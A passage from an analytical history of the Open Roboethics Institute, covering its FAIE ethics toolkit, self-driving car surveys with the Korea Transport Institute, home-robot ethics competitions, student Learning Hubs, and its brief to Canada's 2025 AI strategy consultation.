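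1. The team identifies the people who will use the technology or feel its effects, and works out how they are related to it and to each other.
2. It asks what matters to each group and to society.
3. It examines how the technology would affect those people and their values, and lists the ethical problems it can foresee.
4. It matches each problem with a design, business or communication decision that could prevent or reduce it.

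The safety inspection project is an example. It involves officers and their managers. The officers value their own judgement, which a program seems to overrule when it labels inspections "mandatory", and changing those labels is a design decision.

ORI recommends a mixed team, such as a data scientist, a business leader, a product manager and a communications manager. It warns that the work takes time, unlike a checklist someone could complete in a few minutes. It also intends FAIE for the early stages of a project, not for auditing a finished system. This limit matters because a team using the toolkit is judging its own work. Officers may also have been franker about their software with outside interviewers than they would be with the colleagues who built it.

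In early 2020 ORI published FAIE-H, a healthcare version of FAIE made with graduate students in health informatics at the University of Toronto. It takes users through a fictional hospital's creation of an AI division. The students called it an initial attempt and asked for suggestions. In *AI in Healthcare*, Adamson, Charles and colleagues argued that medicine already has research ethics and medical ethics, but that AI raises further questions about whether doctors and nurses can trust the technology they use. Moon gave Senator Mégie a similar answer about the limits of research ethics boards. ORI's members later adapted FAIE for workplace robots too.

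### Surveys with the Korea Transport Institute

ORI also kept polling the public. Its history dates the opinion polls to 2012–2016, but from 2017 it ran surveys on self-driving cars with the Korea Transport Institute (KOTI), a research agency of the South Korean government. KOTI paid for the work from a four-year government grant, which gave ORI the longer-term funding it had lacked in Canada. ORI's *Public Opinion Surveys on Self-Driving Cars* explained that the results would help South Korea develop its policies.

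For the first survey, in 2017, ORI questioned 1,252 people in the United States and KOTI questioned 500 in South Korea. They asked about cars that can do much of the driving but need a person ready to take over. In four questions, they described a safety feature, such as automatic emergency braking, and asked whether the driver should be able to override it even if this made a crash more likely. Between 44% and 49% of the Americans said yes, compared with 32% to 43% of the South Koreans.

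ORI concluded in *Changing Roles and Responsibilities* (2020) that most Americans wanted the driver to be able to take control, while South Koreans thought a human should not intervene. Both statements are too strong. Support for the override never reached a majority among Americans, and more South Koreans favoured it than opposed it on two of the four questions. For emergency braking, 36% of South Koreans said yes and almost 40% didn't know, so only about a quarter said no. South Koreans were less keen on overrides than Americans, but many were undecided.

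In its 2018 survey, ORI asked 1,374 Americans about sensors that watch the driver. The sample was roughly balanced by age and gender, and ORI randomised the order of paired questions. Both were improvements on the 2015 weapons survey. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Internal Sensors* (2018) gives a margin of error of 3%, which again assumes a random sample.

In this survey, 64% thought such sensors should be mandatory in semi-autonomous cars, but only 49% thought so for ordinary cars. ORI inferred that people already had different expectations of privacy in the two kinds of car. This is doubtful, because when ORI asked which sensors people would be comfortable with, the results for the two kinds differed by no more than about three percentage points. People may instead have had safety in mind, believing that a driver with little to do is more likely to stop watching the road. A clearer result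 was that 72% wanted buyers to be able to refuse to share their car's data with the manufacturer, even when the data would improve safety.

ORI also interviewed 23 Canadian drivers in 2018, most of them aged 35 or under. It reported in *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018) that participants generally supported using data to make driving safer, but disliked the idea of the police using it and wanted to be able to opt out. ORI was surprised that many did not want to take over from an automated feature as long as it was safe. It planned to use the interviews to shape its next polls, and later published the results of another survey as *ORI-KOTI 2020 public opinion poll data*.

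## What happened to the institute after Moon moved to McGill?

Moon became an assistant professor at McGill University in Montréal in the summer of 2019, the year ORI released FAIE. Her department announced her arrival that August in McGill University's *ECE Welcomes Two New Assistant Professors* (2019). She had previously been a senior adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which examined how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. From 2019 to 2021 she sat on the Canadian government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.

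Moon kept running ORI after the move. A Next Canada biography from her time on the advisory council describes her as both a McGill professor and ORI's director, and according to ORI's own history, she led it until 2022. However, one of her profiles lists the directorship among the jobs she held before McGill.

### The McGill laboratory

At McGill, Moon directs the Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent System Ethics (RAISE) lab. The lab studies how robots and other autonomous systems influence what people decide and do, and it tries to give developers practical tools for building such systems responsibly. It is part of the university and separate from ORI, which is a nonprofit, but the two have shared people and projects.

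Rismani is the clearest case. She took her doctorate in the lab while co-directing ORI, according to her biography for Mila, a Montréal AI research institute. Her research there also resembled ORI's. Engineers have used failure mode and effect analysis since 1949 to list the ways a device could go wrong before anyone uses it. *How do AI systems fail socially?*, which she co-wrote and which is listed on Mila's page *Shalaleh Rismani*, extends the method to social and ethical failures, building on a definition by Jason Millar. Its example is COMPAS, software that judges use when making decisions about reoffending. FAIE similarly aims to foresee harm early, though its questions are less technical.

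Another of the lab's papers, *The potential for co-operatives to mitigate AI ethics catastrophes*, listed in Mila's profile of Moon, examined media coverage of AI scandals between 2018 and 2021. It attributed 71% of them to power dynamics that kept people inside the companies from acting, rather than to a lack of knowledge or tools. If that is right, a free toolkit for spotting ethical problems, of the kind ORI produces, would have prevented only a minority of the scandals. The sample is skewed because journalists are more likely to report a scandal in which somebody ignored a warning, but the finding helps explain some of what ORI later proposed to the government.

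### A robot in a difficult household

The lab and ORI worked together most visibly on a robot ethics competition, held online in August 2021 at RO-MAN, a conference on communication between people and robots. They ran it with the University of Waterloo's RoboHub (a robotics facility, not the news website Robohub). The University of Waterloo's *RoboHub staff help to design and host a RoboEthics Competition* (2021) credits all three. In the elevator pilot, ORI had asked people what they wanted before programming the robot. In the competition, engineers first proposed the robot's behaviour, and judges and the public then criticised it.

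Teams programmed a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, to fetch things for a single mother who worked as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home also contained alcohol, the mother's work papers and her handgun. The teams had to come up with ethically difficult situations as well as solutions.

Seven teams tried, but only one sent in a full entry, according to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021). The four graduate students from the University of Toronto named their robot Jeeves. They treated it as an extension of the mother, so that it would do only what she would accept, and gave it five rules:

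1. Only the owner of an item can have the robot deliver it to other people.
2. The robot refuses any delivery that would create a hazard.
3. It does not deliver alcohol when the mother is out.
4. Whoever receives an item must know how to handle it without damaging it.
5. The robot refuses if someone who shouldn't have the item is near the person asking for it.

If the daughter asked Jeeves to take chocolate to the baby while the dog was in the room, Jeeves would refuse, because dogs can't safely eat chocolate. If the boyfriend asked for a drink, Jeeves would bring it only at the mother's request.

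The eleven judges generally found the rules easy to understand and program, but they kept thinking of cases the rules handled badly. Timothy Lee, a mechatronics expert, asked what would happen if the mother was drunk. Tae Wan Kim, a professor of business ethics, imagined an armed thief breaking in and the daughter needing the gun to defend herself. Jeeves would give the gun only to the mother. Other judges wondered whom the robot would obey if the mother had bought it with a girlfriend.

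ORI also polled 172 people, mostly Americans, through SurveyMonkey. It reported in Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) that about 43% thought the solution was effective and about 18% did not, with most of the rest undecided. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. That figure is more useful to a designer than the approval rating, because it concerns the assumption behind the whole design. ORi's care-robot poll had also asked how far a robot should obey its owner.

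*Roboethics as a Design Challenge*, the organisers' paper, states that the format turned ethics into a task for "anyone with basic programming skills". That seems optimistic, since six of the seven teams did not finish.

For the second competition, at the 2022 robotics conference ICRA, the organisers split the task. Teams first wrote a policy for what the robot should fetch and for whom, and then, in a hackathon open to newcomers, participants could program one of the policies. Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022) describes five entries, from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States:

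- Value Trained Fetch-Bot learned by trial and error, with rewards for fetching items from permitted parts of the house.
- R2D2 used a database of risk ratings to put numbers on how dangerous a situation was.
- Emotion and Context Aware Behaviour Trees had the robot check what it knew about the request, including who was asking, their emotional state and what they had requested before.
- EthioFetch checked whether a delivery was safe, and whether both the person asking and the destination had permission to access the item.
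- Ethical Home Robot checked the rules for the item and the mental state of the person asking, followed safety protocols during the delivery and listened for feedback afterwards.

The last of these could deal with Lee's drunk mother if the robot could tell she was drunk. Fetch-Bot's rewards leave more of the problem unsolved, since somebody still has to decide which parts of the house are permitted. ORI welcomed the rise from one entry to five as a sign of growing interest, which it probably was, though a written policy is also much less work than a robot that runs in a simulator.

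### The Learning Hubs

In the autumn of 2021, ORI started two reading groups for undergraduates, called Learning Hubs, one at McGill and one at Waterloo. Graduate students and professionals already had courses and reading groups on AI ethics, but undergraduates had trouble finding anything suitable for beginners, and some in technical degrees said their courses covered little relevant ethics. The groups met on Zoom every two weeks for a semester and admitted students from any subject.

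Two of the student leaders, Cheng Lin and Vivian Qiang, described the hubs' first year in the Open Roboethics Institute's *2022 ORI Learning Hubs*. Lin was studying electrical engineering and Qiang public health. In one session, a computer science student and a cognitive science student led a discussion of whether AI's help against climate change was worth the carbon emissions from running it. Lin and Qiang also worked on the paper about the robot competition, so the hubs, the competition and the McGill lab drew on some of the same students.

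ORI ran hubs again in 2022, at McGill and the University of Guelph, and then stopped organising them centrally so that more people could start their own. ORI's *Learning Hub Guidelines* (2024) supplies readings and questions for 12 sessions, on subjects such as bias, chatbots, AI in war and how to regulate harmful systems. In a typical meeting, one participant first summarises the readings for five minutes, partly to help anyone who hasn't done them. The group then discusses the topic for 20 minutes and spends another 20 on personal reflection.

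According to the Open Roboethics Institute's *Learning Hubs Guidelines*, some students said the experience had influenced their choice of career. ORI gives no attendance figures, and accounts from a few enthusiastic students don't show how the programme worked for everyone who joined. The guide is easy to copy, and ORI doesn't have to run every group, although it still offers orientation and training to student leaders.

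### New directors

Moon handed over the directorship in 2022, after ten years. Rismani is now executive director, Jordan Eshpeter and Muriam Fancy are on the board, and Moon's title is founder and adviser. On her website, Moon calls herself ORI's "founder and former director".

The handover preserved some continuity because Rismani was already a director and a member of Moon's lab. She has since finished her doctorate and become a postdoctoral researcher at McGill, and Moon still writes with her for ORI. ORI's focus changed more than its leadership did, as the institute turned to how robots affect people's jobs.

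### Workers and robots

ORI held two roundtables on this subject at symposiums of the Canadian Robotics Council, a nonprofit that the University of Toronto's Robotics Institute helped found in 2023. The first was in Toronto in June 2024, at a symposium that drew more than 160 people, according to the University of Toronto's *Robotics skills-training can tackle productivity crisis*. ORI wrote in *Reflecting on Worker Impact at the CRC Robotics Symposium* that participants in both years thought robots reorganise work and change who is accountable for it, as well as replacing individual tasks. They thought robots could make work safer, but worried about job losses and about some workers bearing more of the risk than others.

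Rismani hosted the second roundtable on 9 October 2025. According to the Canadian Robotics Council's *From Dialogue to Design* (2025), participants were to spend an hour testing a draft robotics version of FAIE on real or imagined workplaces. ORI had designed the original toolkit for AI without a body. A robot shares physical space with workers and can directly change what their jobs involve, so the draft needed to cover questions such as when and how to consult workers and how to protect their safety and chances of promotion. ORI hoped to leave with a better draft, a set of worked examples and perhaps a working group. Its home page still offers the original toolkit and the Learning Hub guide, but no robotics version.

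The roundtables also informed *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, a brief for the federal government's consultation on a national AI strategy. Rismani and Moon wrote it with Shane Saunderson of McMaster University and Hallie Siegel, the council's chief executive. The brief argues that companies often abandon automation projects, or gain little from them, because they consult workers only after choosing the system.

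Rismani and colleagues described three obstacles to involving workers. Most companies have no formal process for it, and small ones in particular lack the time and money. Companies often don't know who should represent the workforce. And many workers distrust automation because of past experience. Rismani and colleagues wrote that workers often focus "myopically" on the threat, but that this focus was often justified.

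The 2024 federal budget had set aside $50 million over four years to retrain workers affected by AI. But according to the brief, training individuals won't help much if their employers are too unsure of themselves to adopt the technology. Robots also make training harder. Anyone can practise on a copy of Microsoft Excel, but a robot that moves among warehouse workers requires different skills and safety training from one that paints cars behind a barrier.

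Rismani and colleagues made three proposals:

- **Automation stewards.** Governments would create and support roles for workers trained to guide the introduction of robots from the start. Stewards would represent their colleagues when a company explores and buys technology, check that it fits safety standards and workers' well-being, and build up the company's own expertise.
- **Shared places to experiment.** Start-up incubators would teach companies how to involve workers, with FAIE as one possible tool. The government would also widen the remit of the Living Labs, eight federally supported sites where companies test digital technology, to include effects on society.
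- **Trials of new economic and governance models.** Grants or tax incentives would reward companies that involve workers. Other trials would include profit-sharing, cooperatives, and joint committees of workers and managers.

The first proposal is the most distinctive, and it addresses the complaint about timing because a steward would be there before the company bought anything. But the brief leaves out who would choose the stewards, who would pay for their time and whether they could stop a purchase. These details matter because a steward's two jobs can conflict. A steward is supposed to help a small company buy robots by building its confidence in robotics, but may need to oppose a robot when representing colleagues. The joint committees in the third proposal could give stewards some independence, and the grants could cover their time, so the proposals would probably work better together.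 They also go further than FAIE towards addressing the problem of power that the McGill paper on cooperatives identified.

The evidence for the brief's central claim is modest, mainly agreement among people who attended two discussions about responsible robotics, with some support from reports by the union Unifor and the Future Skills Centre, a federally funded body. Rismani and colleagues did not compare success rates between projects that consulted workers early and projects that didn't. Companies that consult early may also be better managed in other ways.

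### Two consultations on AI

The government's consultation lasted 30 days in October 2025, and ministers called it a "national sprint". In an open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, civil liberties groups, unions, academics and others refused to take part. They objected that 30 days was too short for organisations with few resources, that the survey used leading questions and favoured business interests, and that the accompanying task force had no representatives of human rights or civil liberties groups. They asked for a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a new survey, and said they would run their own People's Consultation on AI.

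The official exercise drew 64,600 responses to its 26 questions. Geist reported in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the government had used four AI models to read the responses and identify common themes. A coalition of civil liberties groups also complained, in ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), that AI was assessing the responses in place of public officials.

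Rismani signed the open letter as an individual, giving McGill as her affiliation, and ORI was not among the organisations that signed. ORI sent its brief to the consultation that the signatories had refused to join. Her signature did not bind ORI, and an organisation can reasonably criticise a consultation and still want to influence it, but her refusal to take part is somewhat hard to reconcile with ORI's submission.

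ORI then also took part in the alternative, the People's Consultation, which opened on 21 January 2026 and accepted anything from expert analyses to the results of neighbourhood discussions. On 25 February, ORI held an evening roundtable in Concordia University's library building in Montréal, where people could voice concerns about robots and AI and write submissions together. According to the announcement, Open Roboethics Institute's *Community Roundtable*, participants needed no technical background. SEIZE, a Concordia group that helps to start cooperatives, supported the event.

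The organisers extended the deadline from 15 to 23 March and sent the results to the government a week later. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reported that several of the 65 submissions raised job losses, which ORI had also recently discussed. In the covering email, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, Cynthia Khoo of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked to ORI's roundtable as an example of the local discussions behind some submissions, though the link doesn't establish that ORI's participants sent one in.

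The People's Consultation's 65 submissions can't be compared directly with the official survey's 64,600 responses, because a group's written argument isn't equivalent to an answer to a survey question. Both had the same sampling problem as ORi's early polls. The People's Consultation was better suited to collecting arguments and experiences that the official survey had not asked about.

### Where ORI is now

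ORI took part in at least two more events that spring. On 1 April, Rismani was a keynote speaker at a Montréal evening for robotics companies, Worldwide Robotics Hub's *Robotics Startup Night* (2026). On 17 April, ORI hosted a workshop at a Waterloo symposium about how to involve the public more fairly in decisions about robots. The symposium programme listed ORI separately from the RAISE lab. The event page, Open Roboethics Institute's *Waterloo RoboHub Symposium* (2026), lists only three attendees, though it may have missed people who were already at the symposium and walked in.

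ORI now appears to be centred in Montréal. Its executive director and founder both work there, and its February roundtable was held there. FAIE still gave Vancouver as its place of publication in 2019. ORI's website lists a New York address, but this is almost certainly left over from a website template, since it appears beside dummy Latin text and the email address "youremail@yourdomain.com". ORI's legal address could still be in British Columbia, which could be checked in the corporate register.

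ORI's staff and income are harder to establish. On its website, ORI names the executive director, the two board members and Moon, and thanks its volunteers, but does not say whether anyone receives a salary. Rismani also has her research post at McGill. The few sums ORI has disclosed for this period are small. According to the organisers' *Challenge Overview* for the robot competition, ORI paid for a $500 "citizen's award", while an engineering design chair at UBC funded the $1,000 first prize.
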